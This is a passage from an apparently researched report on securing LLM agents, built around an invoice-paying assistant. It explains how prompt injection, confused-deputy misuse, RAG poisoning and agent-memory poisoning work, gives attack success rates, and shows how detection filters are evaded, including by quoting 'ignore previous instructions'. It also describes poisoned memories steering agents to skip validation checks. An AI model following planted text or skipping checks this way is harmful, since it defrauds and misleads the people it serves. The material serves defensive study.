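Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Beyond the Mandate*. They used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model writes a STRIDE analysis, and had a language model judge how far the results overlapped. The STRIDE-GPT runs fully or partly covered 32 of the 48 threats.

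The test used MAESTRO's threats as the answer key, so MAESTRO could not miss any of them, and a threat that only STRIDE-GPT found would not count in STRIDE-GPT's favour. The result therefore does not show that STRIDE misses a third of the threats MAESTRO catches, and it is weak evidence of what a person using STRIDE would have found. Not all of the threats in the answer key are speculative, though. Aviv and colleagues built working attacks for the eight they had rated high-risk and ran them on their own testbed, since no complete public deployment was available.

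Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, reviewed the academic literature up to June 2025 and selected eight papers about methods for AI systems. MAESTRO was not among these methods. Six of the papers used a case study to evaluate their method, one used a proof of concept and one used a usability study.

They applied three of these methods to a small company's real system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. The system is similar to the invoice assistant but doesn't handle payments. The methods found different threats, and they gave limited help in finding supply-chain problems and problems involving people. For the invoice assistant, these would include a tampered model from the outside developer and a misled clerk.

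Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues scored the methods by how much of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications they covered. This is a reasonable way to compare the three methods, but it can't test the list itself. A method can also cover a category such as prompt injection without leading anyone to the particular email that matters. Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results and gave their opinions of the methods without using them.

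*Securing Agentic AI* (2025) criticises STRIDE, PASTA (another general method) and OWASP's list for failing to follow threats through an agent's memory, planning and tools. It then applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks. The criticism is plausible, but applying MAESTRO doesn't show what a team using STRIDE would have missed on the same network.

### Language models that draft threat models

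A language model might speed up threat modelling, which yields only one or two threats an hour when done by hand. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested this without relying on experts to say which threats are real. They used two practice applications deliberately built with known vulnerabilities, AzureGoat with 7 and a mock bank called VulnBank with 63. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 and a store of threat lists, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library. An expert marked a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

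| | AzureGoat (7 known) | VulnBank (63 known) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, without extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, two runs with extra documentation, merged | not needed | 58 |

For VulnBank, the fairer comparison is 46 against 35, because Microsoft's tool did not get the extra documentation. Microsoft's tool covered none of the ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, while the best ThreMoLIA runs covered all ten.

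That last result may not be a failure of STRIDE, because the experiment can't separate the possible causes. ThreMoLIA also uses STRIDE, but adds MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for language-model applications, and uses a language model to apply all three. Its advantage could come from the AI lists, the model or both. To find out, someone would have to run the same model with and without the lists. ThreMoLIA's best result beat Microsoft's tool by 23 vulnerabilities, and AI vulnerabilities account for only ten of that difference, so the model probably helped with ordinary web flaws too.

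Adamov and colleagues measured coverage, which is like recall, and did not count false positives. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching vulnerability, and that an automatic check removes threats the model has made up. Both points are fair, but a tool could still reach full coverage by producing a thousand threats, and someone would have to read them all. GPT-5 may also have seen the practice applications during training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but the model might still recognise a familiar design.

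An earlier paper on the tool, *ThreMoLIA* (2025), notes that there is no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model. Results also seem to depend heavily on the choice of answers. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*. They compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that involve biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly overall and were especially weak at finding the threats that experts found.

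Part of the difference may be that people who build practice applications tend to plant well-known types of flaw, while an expert's list includes threats specific to one system. The scoring also differed, because Mollaeefar and colleagues matched threats automatically with a model that compares the meaning of sentences. Such a model could match "a thief changes the bank details in the database" with "a thief persuades the clerk to change the bank details", even though the two threats need different defences. The quality of a tool's output depended about as much on the prompting as on the underlying model's reasoning ability, so newer models may well do better.

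Even a long list of known threats can be incomplete. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a test of three models on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models proposed some plausible threats that were not among the 745, although their output still lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. If a grader counts these as wrong, precision comes out too low. Recall can come out too high, because a threat missing from both the model's output and the list is never counted. No study that scores threats against a fixed list can detect this error. In the invoice example, if the assistant faced twenty threats and nobody knew about ten of them, the team's recall would be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

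Language models also have trouble sorting threats, which is a smaller job than finding them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling.

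A more modest use is to have the model write a first draft for an expert to correct. In *Auspex* (2025), experts reviewed these drafts, corrected their STRIDE labels, and mostly agreed that the tool improved the experience of threat modelling. Their approval doesn't show that they overlooked fewer threats, and an expert who starts from a fluent draft might search less hard for what it left out. It seems sensible for a small company to run a drafting tool more than once and merge the results, since merging two runs helped on VulnBank. It also seems sensible to have someone who knows the payment process write their own list of threats before reading the draft.

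### What developers of agents defend against

A team can also find a threat without acting on it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all dealt with risks in agents they were building. The developers ranked five risks to their own product. They also drew a diagram of one risk that their team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the controls for each.

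Many of the developers' worries were about whether the agent works. Nineteen mentioned inaccurate output, and sixteen mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace. On security, fourteen mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, ten mentioned harm to the tools and data connected to the agent, and three mentioned attackers gaining access to the agent. One developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection from prompt injection at every step.

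The ten kinds of risk that the researchers identified from the interviews did not include poisoned training data or a poisoned document store. The interviewees may have overlooked these risks, but the questionnaire before each interview asked about risks specific to agents, which may have steered them away from the training pipeline.

The most common controls made the agent less free to act. Fifteen developers restricted it to predetermined actions, answers or formats, and seven had users confirm or revise its actions. Fourteen validated the agent's work (in some cases with a second model), eleven filtered its inputs or outputs, and nine limited which data and tools it could access. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, since many also ran on language models. Another weakness was that some rules existed only in the agent's prompt, which led one developer to say that "the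 constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints".

Developers prioritised risks that threatened the product's success, such as poor performance or losing a client. Twenty-two said that controls added engineering costs, and fifteen described risks that came from another team's component or that they saw as someone else's job. One developer had put off dealing with the exploitation of users' trust in the agent because that work was scheduled for much later on the roadmap. In the invoice assistant, the thief exploits the clerk's trust in the agent to get the changed bank details past the clerk.

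These numbers are counts of people who raised a subject in an hour's conversation, so a developer who never mentioned access limits may still have had them. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people with experience of handling such risks, at a single company with an internal AI ethics board, so developers elsewhere may well do less. The interviews show which controls people say they use, but not whether those controls would stop an attacker. Ten developers said they had trouble assessing the risks of their agents at all, for example because they couldn't get enough realistic cases from a client to test on.

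## What follows from the system's design alone

Before anyone attacks an AI system, an engineer can work out the worst that an attacker could do by looking at which text reaches the model and which tools the model can call. This information isn't enough to work out how likely that outcome is.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$, it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

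$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,x_2,\dots,x_t)$$

In the invoice assistant, the first few hundred tokens might be the company's standing instructions and the next thousand a supplier's email. The formula takes both as a single list of tokens, with no separate place for commands. Developers can put markers around the email or train the model to give the company's instructions priority, but the markers are also tokens, and the training only changes the probabilities. The model may well ignore a hidden instruction in the email, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

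In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns that many security professionals assume the two attacks are conceptually similar. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who types a fragment of SQL changes what the command does. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text itself separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

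A model's input doesn't separate instructions from data. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection because both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees that the two look similar at first but argues that the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection, which may never be fully mitigated. He also warns against filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly.

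This is an argument about current models, and somebody could conceivably build one with a separate channel for commands. Better training also makes attacks fail more often, which is worth having. But an attacker can usually try again. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of twenty emails gets through is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

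Real attempts are not independent. A filter that stops one wording may stop similar ones, and a clever attacker may learn from each failure. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem a company solves once and moves on from.

### The confused deputy, step by step

The doctored-PDF fraud turned the assistant into a confused deputy. The argument that this is possible takes five steps:

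1. The supplier-record system accepts changes from the assistant, which has the right password, and refuses them from suppliers, who don't.
2. The assistant chooses its tool calls by running a model on an input that includes suppliers' emails.
3. Nothing in the model's design stops the text of an email from affecting that choice.
4. The resulting call carries the assistant's password, whoever's words prompted it.
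5. A supplier who finds the right words can therefore make any change that the assistant can make.

Stronger passwords don't help, because the login in step 4 is genuine. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix a confused deputy by making it check the rights of whoever sent each request. The assistant's software can't do this reliably, because it can't trace the call to a particular sentence in the input. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises companies to limit the damage instead of hoping for a complete fix.

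To estimate that damage, he suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the tools. With the invoice assistant, such an attacker could exploit the fact that small payments go through without the clerk. If "small" means under €500 and there is no daily limit, two hundred payments of €499 come to almost €100,000. A daily limit in the payment system would cap the loss however the attacker words the email. It would also cap losses from the model's own mistakes, which, as Microsoft points out, can lead to anything the agent is able to do for its user.

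David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a supplier may submit an invoice and ask for its bank details to be changed, but may not edit the record. While the assistant is reading the supplier's email, it should be able to do only those two things. The rule is good for deciding which tools to switch off, but it is harder to follow when the assistant's whole job is to act on what outsiders send.

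### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a quick test for whether an attacker could use an agent to steal data. The agent is vulnerable if it combines three properties:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images that an attacker could control;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

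The attacker uses text to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it somewhere, and each property makes one part of this attack possible. A single tool can have all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It could read public reports that anyone could write, open private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. External communication is easy to overlook, because loading an image from a web address can be enough to pass data to whoever owns the address.

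The invoice assistant can't reply to suppliers, but it arguably has a weak form of the third property. If the model writes the reference text on each payment, the supplier can read that text on its bank statement. An attacker could try to get the model to copy another supplier's prices into that text.

The trifecta is only about stolen data, however, and a thief who wants money doesn't need any data to leave the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more attacks by widening the properties. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session:

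- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a record or a schedule. An agent that needs all three must not run on its own and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check.

The invoice assistant has all three. It reads suppliers' emails (A), has access to contracts and supplier records (B), and schedules payments (C). The clerk supervises large payments and new bank details, but small payments go through without supervision, so the design breaks the rule.

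The company could try to remove A, the untrusted input, by accepting emails only from known suppliers, much as Meta suggests filtering a coding agent's data by author. That fails when a thief has taken over a known supplier's mailbox. Removing B, the access to private data, would leave the assistant unable to look up anything useful. The company could restrict C, the ability to take actions, by having the clerk approve every payment. This formally satisfies the rule, but Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

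Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, praised the rule but objected to Meta's diagram marking every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

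The reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on the word "sensitive". A team that thinks of B as "private data" could give an agent A and C, let it edit a public price list, and believe that it had followed the rule. A and B without C can be harmful too. If the assistant could only write recommendations and the clerk entered every change by hand, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant recommend the thief's account number. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, but in a payments office it can cost as much money as a hijacked tool.

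Meta's rule applies only within a session, which leaves a gap between sessions. A company might have one session read the email and write a note, and a fresh session read the note and schedule the payment. Each session looks safer than the original, but the note can carry the thief's words into the second. To close the gap, the software has to track where the note came from.

### Labels that follow the data

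Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to every piece of data and updating the labels as the software combines the data. Let T stand for trusted and U for untrusted, with U ranking below T. If a result $y$ comes from inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, it takes the lowest label among them:

$$t(y)=\min\{t(x_1),\dots,t(x_n)\}$$

Before a sensitive tool runs, ordinary code checks the label of the call and the labels of its arguments (the values passed to the tool, such as an amount). If $c$ is the call and $a_1$ to $a_m$ are its arguments, the strictest policy is

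$$\text{run the tool only if}\quad \min\{t(c),t(a_1),\dots,t(a_m)\}=T$$

Code makes this check without relying on the model's judgment, so clever wording can't override it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built on this principle. FIDES can also set a different requirement for each argument. For example, a policy for sending messages might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the body.

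Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €300. In the simplest version of the assistant, one model reads the company's instructions, labelled T, and the email, labelled U. Its next tool call gets the label $\min\{T,U\}=U$, so the payment tool refuses it. This is secure, but the assistant would never pay anyone, because every payment starts with an email.

A better design uses two models. A planning model reads only the company's instructions and decides on the steps. The other model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the supplier number and the amount. The software stores those values in variables, which the planning model can refer to by name but can't read.

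| Item | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Choice to call the payment tool | The planning model, which has read only the company's instructions | T |
| Supplier number and amount | The email | U |
| Account number | The supplier's record, found using the supplier number | $\min\{T,U\}=U$ |

The last label applies even though the record itself is trusted, because the email determined which record the software opened. A thief could have used the email to steer the payment to a different supplier. Under the strict policy, the tool still refuses.

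The company therefore has to write an exception. For example, ordinary code could compare the supplier number and amount with a list of unpaid orders that staff have entered, and relabel the values as trusted if they match exactly. Raising a label like this is called endorsement. A hostile email can then at most trigger a payment that the company already expects to make, perhaps before the goods arrive. The white text in the doctored PDF can't change the plan, because the planning model never reads it. No exception lets an account number from an email into a supplier's record, so that change still has to go to the clerk.

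FIDES can base exceptions on how much information a value can carry. A choice from a fixed list of $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 64 orders at most six. Neither answer has room for a hidden instruction, but free text does. Even a one-bit answer can do damage if the question is "Has the clerk approved this?", so the company still has to check what each answer will control.

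Labels can protect secrets as well. Here each item carries the set $R$ of people allowed to read it, and a result may go only to those allowed to read all of its inputs:

$$R(y)=R(x_1)\cap\dots\cap R(x_n)$$

If staff and supplier 1 may read one contract, and staff and supplier 2 may read another, only staff may read a summary of both. Code can then block an email of that summary to either supplier.

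### CaMeL and the six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs that aim to make it impossible for untrusted text an agent has taken in to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

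| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the wrong action picked, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Produce a false answer about its own document |
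| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Put a false value in a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Put a false value into the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

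In the map-reduce example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, a malicious file can include instructions to send other documents to an attacker. In the safer version, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether that file contains an invoice. A malicious file can then do no more than get classified as an invoice, which the attacker could also have achieved by sending a real one.

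CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is the best-known example of "code then execute". The planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and a separate interpreter runs it. The program can call tools and hand untrusted text to a model that has no tools. Each value carries a record of where it came from, and the interpreter checks the company's policies before every tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both implement the dual-LLM pattern.

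CaMeL is more precise than sandboxing, which restricts a program's access to the rest of the computer. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, a general-purpose language whose features make it hard to verify in advance where data will flow, and recommends a smaller language built for security.

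These guarantees hold, but each covers only some attacks. In the dual-LLM design, an email can't add a tool call to a plan that the planning model made without reading the email, but it can still supply false values for the calls already there. FIDES stops secret data from flowing directly into a message, but an observer may learn something from which actions the agent takes. For instance, if the agent emails a supplier only when a contract contains a penalty clause, the supplier can infer the clause from receiving an email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost every outgoing action once the agent had read anything secret.

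### What the designs cost, and who uses them

Part of the loss in usefulness is also predictable from the design. For some tasks, such as sending the latest three emails to a colleague, the same plan works whatever the data contain. Other plans depend on what the agent reads. If a user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", the planning model can't choose its tools until it has read the list, and reading it may lower the model's label.

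Costa and colleagues measured the effect of hiding data on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. With the policy checks off, the data-hiding mechanism reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent running on the same OpenAI model, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model. Hiding the data left more actions available under the policies. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may differ with newer ones.

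The larger practical problem is that a label can only go down during a session, so after reading one suspicious page, an agent may have to refuse every sensitive action until the session ends. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by telling the agent what would make a blocked call acceptable. The agent might need to complete a missing step, get approval for that one call, or pass the data through a trusted program that cleans it. It can also open a temporary branch of the conversation, read the suspicious page there, and bring back only a value in a fixed format, such as a number within a set range.

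APPA checks each call before it runs, and checks what the tool returns before it reaches the model. The timing matters for tools that read and send in one operation, such as Kravchenko and colleagues' example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A checker that based its decision only on what the agent had already read would allow the call, and would record the ledger read only after the email had been sent.

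In tests with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, APPA completed 88% to 90% of the tasks with no successful attacks observed. Versions with the protection off completed 90% to 92.5%. With one of the models, removing the advice about blocked calls cut completion to 35%, and removing the temporary branches cut it to 56.5%. So most of the task completion lost to blocking seems to be recoverable. On another benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA completed only 64% to 77% of the tasks.

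A company could lose more than two points on its own work, though. Each protected system had a single policy, and the thousands of runs repeated the same 20 workflows, so they are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks. Two configurations based on FIDES completed fewer than half of the Bench-Corp tasks, but their policies left out several rules that the tasks tested, such as exactly who may receive a document. The comparison therefore reflects the policies as much as the software.

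At least one of these designs, FIDES, has reached a commercial toolkit. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced it as part of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, labels spread automatically through tool calls, and the framework enforces policies before a sensitive tool runs. The method is now available, but its release doesn't show how many companies have turned it on or written good policies for it.

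It is less clear whether any product uses CaMeL itself. Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform uses a related idea, Contextual Agent Security. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes it as checking proposed tool calls against the user's intent and rules written in plain language. Judging intent probably can't offer the same kind of guarantee as comparing labels.

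### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee of this kind holds only for the policy as written and the labels as assigned. If the company labels every email from a known supplier as trusted, emails that a thief sends from the supplier's stolen mailbox get that label too. The code will then approve the fraudulent change, as the policy says it should. A policy that protects the payment tool but does not cover the tool for editing supplier records would also fail without any error in the software.

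The contract index is harder to label because suppliers wrote parts of the contracts. If the company labels the contracts U, the assistant can't rely on their payment terms without an exception. If it labels them T, any false or hostile wording that staff overlooked becomes trusted as well. It may make sense to have staff enter the payment terms in a separate table and label only that table T.

A label records where a document came from, not whether its contents are true, so a correctly labelled invoice from an honest supplier can still show the wrong amount. Fixed formats don't guarantee accuracy either. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a hijacked branch can return a false value that the format allows. A genuine request to change a supplier's bank details and a fraudulent one both arrive by email with the label U. To tell them apart, somebody has to get evidence from elsewhere, for example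 by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

The monthly training job also creates a problem for the labels. The archive contains text from suppliers, so if the lowest-label rule applied to training, the new model's weights would be untrusted, and so would everything the model produced. The assistant could then do nothing sensitive without an exception. FIDES avoids this by assuming that the model is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a model that outsiders can't influence, but this company retrains its model on text that outsiders helped write. If the planning model had a backdoor, it could propose a harmful call after reading only trusted text, and the call would be labeled T.

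## Experiments on retrieved documents and agent memory

A retrieval system's design allows a false document to change an answer, but only experiments can show how often this happens. To succeed, a planted document must be returned by the search for the attacker's target question (the retrieval condition) and must change the model's answer once it is in the input (the answer condition).

Suppose the invoice assistant searches the contract index for "When are Norwell's invoices due?" and keeps the two closest passages. Somebody has planted one of the four passages below. The similarity scores are made up for this example.

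| Passage | Similarity | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: "Norwell's invoices are due in 5 days" | 0.86 | Yes |
| Norwell's contract: "Payment is due 30 days after invoice" | 0.79 | Yes |
| Another supplier's contract: "Payment is due in 14 days" | 0.64 | No |
| A memo about parking at Norwell's warehouse | 0.41 | No |

The model now has two contradictory statements and could base its answer on either. If the planted passage had odd wording and scored 0.60, it would not be retrieved. If it only repeated the question, it would score close to 1 and be retrieved, but it would contain no false date. Two planted passages scoring above 0.79 would push the real contract out of the results. Adding a million more parking memos would not affect which passages are retrieved, because the memos would all score below the cut-off.

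### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived these two conditions and built an attack to meet both. In the version that assumes less knowledge, the attacker can't read the document store, query the model or find out which embedding model the search uses. But the attacker chooses the exact question in advance and can add five passages for it. Each passage contains the question, to help meet the retrieval condition, and a short false text, to help meet the answer condition.

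The researchers tested the attack with 100 short factual questions and a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, from which the search returned five passages per question. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. On two larger stores, of 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, the rates were 99% and 91%. The automatic scoring was slightly generous because it counted any response that contained the attacker's answer. For GPT-4 on the Wikipedia store, the automatic score was 97%, but the researchers got 92% when they read the responses themselves.

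Planting only part of the attack shows why both conditions matter. These are the results for PaLM 2 on the same store:

| What the attacker planted | Planted passages that the search returned | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false text alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false text | 96% | 97% |

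The advantage of false facts over instructions depends on the store. On the 5.2-million-passage store, instructions worked 93% of the time, and the false text without the question worked every time.

The 97% also depends on how many passages the attacker can plant. When the attacker planted five passages and the retriever returned five, planted text made up 96% of what the model read, so the model rarely had a correct passage for comparison. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber correct ones in the results. Its attack, CorruptRAG, needs one planted text, which presents the false answer as a correction backed by the latest data. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also uses one document per question. The document describes how the accepted answer changed and claims that several sources agree on the new answer.

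Text like this could be hard to spot in a contract index, because genuine amendments also state that the old terms no longer apply.

### How a company's index differs

In laboratory experiments, attackers usually know the exact wording of the question, and their passages enter the document store intact. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slightly rephrasing the question can halve an attack's effectiveness, and that document processing can split planted text into fragments that the search is less likely to find. It also proposes an attack designed to cope with such conditions, so they are more obstacles for an attacker than defences.

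Write access matters more. Anyone can try to edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of its documents. Only staff add contracts to the invoice assistant's index, so an outsider would have to get false wording into a contract that somebody signs, or take over a staff account. An insider would only have to upload a file.

Once an attacker can write to the index, the rest of the attack may be easier than in the laboratory. The assistant probably runs almost the same search for every invoice, so the attacker can easily guess it. The index may also contain only one genuine passage about a supplier's payment terms, whereas Wikipedia might have several on the same fact. So the 97% is better read as a warning about what could happen after an attacker gains write access than as the chance of gaining it. The damage would be limited,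 because the assistant takes payment terms from the index but account numbers from the supplier records. A false passage could get a thief's invoice paid early, but it could not redirect an honest supplier's money.

### Filters for planted passages

Many defences score each retrieved passage for signs that an attacker planted it, and remove those that score above a threshold. Such a filter can miss planted passages or remove clean ones. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) suspected that filters do well in tests partly because the planted passages used in the tests repeat the question, which makes them easy to detect.

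Researchers deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt for the test, missed 76% of the edited passages, compared with 19% of the originals. The attacker lost little by making the edit, since the search still returned 93% of the passages. Zou and colleagues found a much lower rate, 48%, when they tested false text alone, so the retrieval rate probably depends on the search software and how many results it returns.

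Kumar and Sahaym also distinguish how well a filter ranks passages from how well it decides which to remove. Suppose clean passages get suspicion scores of 0.1 to 0.3, planted ones get 0.4 to 0.5, and the filter removes anything above 0.6. The filter ranks every planted passage as more suspicious than every clean one, but removes nothing. They produced a similar failure in a filter of their own by padding planted medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones. The filter still scored a planted passage higher than a clean one about 95% of the time, but at its set threshold it missed 98.6% of the planted passages. With the threshold moved to allow 5% false alarms, it missed 32%.

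Of the 21 published evaluations of defences they surveyed, at least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as repeated text. Twelve did not report how often the filter removed clean passages at the threshold it used. That omission is serious for a company. Across Kumar and Sahaym's four document collections, RAGuard removed about 10% of clean passages, and a filter that looks for contradictions removed 42%. If a search returns five clean passages and the filter removes each with a 10% chance, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is

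$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41$$

and the lost passage might be the one with the payment terms.

These experiments provide stronger evidence against trusting published detection rates than for ranking the filters. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own rebuilt version of RAGuard rather than its developers' software, and their method for predicting which tests would be too easy got the direction wrong in 40 of 90 individual comparisons.

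A filter for planted instructions can miss planted facts. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors reliably caught injected instructions, but a false statement such as "Norwell's invoices are due in 5 days" contains no instruction to catch. A filter that looks for contradictions might catch the false due date but pass an instruction to email the contract to an outsider, because the instruction doesn't contradict anything. Testing a filter on only one kind of planted text therefore doesn't show a company how it will handle the other.

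### Passages the asker may not read

Retrieval can also leak genuine documents to honest users. Suppose the company lets warehouse staff use the assistant to check delivery dates, and the assistant searches the same contract index for them. A driver asks what Norwell charges for late changes, and the closest passage is a confidential price schedule. If the search ranks by similarity alone, it adds the schedule to the model's input, and the driver gets the prices.

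This threat follows from the design, and so does the remedy, which is to search only among the passages the asker may read. If $R(d)$ is the set of people allowed to read passage $d$, a search by person $u$ should return

$$\text{the } k \text{ passages most similar to } q \text{ among } \{d : u\in R(d)\}$$

Checking permissions after the search can also protect the documents if it happens before any text reaches the model, but it can leave too few passages. If the search keeps only the two closest passages and the asker may not read either, the asker gets nothing, even if the third passage is permitted and answers the question. Telling the model to keep the prices secret does not replace either check.

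The check also has to use the driver's permissions. If the search runs under the assistant's account, which can read every contract, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of anyone who asks. Each chunk needs the permissions of the document it came from, kept current. If the indexing job last copied them a month ago, somebody who lost access last week can still find the text.

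An agent's saved notes need the same access permissions as the documents they summarise. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites MEXTRA, an earlier study in which probing an agent's memory revealed private data from its interactions with users.

### Why an attack on memory lasts

An injection can outlast its session if the agent has long-term memory, because the agent searches its saved notes before each new task. A planted note can influence the agent whenever it matches a task, even after someone has deleted the original email or file. Some agents also save each successful task as an example to copy. If a planted note leads an agent to skip a check and the task still appears to succeed, the agent may save that task as another example of skipping the check.

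Xu and colleagues used ordinary conversation to plant instructions, such as a preference for always using a certain tool, in the memory of agents running on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then cleared the conversation history before giving the agents a harmless task, so that any effect had to come from memory. The agents chose the wrong tool in more than 90% of trials and used tools in the wrong order in 53% to 69%. Agents with clean or harmless memories never did either. The wrong choice of tool also persisted for more than 30 rounds. Using tools in the wrong order could matter a great deal for the invoice assistant, which might schedule a payment before checking the contract.

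But an agent with memory is supposed to follow stored preferences, and a user who saves a bad preference in their own memory mostly harms themselves. The results matter most where several people share a memory or where the agent saves notes based on text from outsiders. If the invoice assistant kept notes, they would be based on such text, since every case starts with a supplier's email. An outsider could therefore find its notes easier to poison than the contract index.

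In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) planted false experiences, rather than direct commands, in the memory of a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. The agent reads documentation and runs any code it contains. A malicious file caused it to build a memory store with 100 ordinary records and ten that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation, as proven practice. The planted records made up 9% of the store but 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) that the agent retrieved across 12 test requests.

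This is strong evidence for the retrieval condition but little evidence for the answer condition, because the 47.9% doesn't measure how often the agent went on to take a shortcut. Srivastava and He wrote both the records and the test requests, and they describe the setting as close to white-box, since the attacker knows which files the agent will read. An attacker who can get an agent to run code from a document may have quicker ways to do harm than editing the agent's memory.

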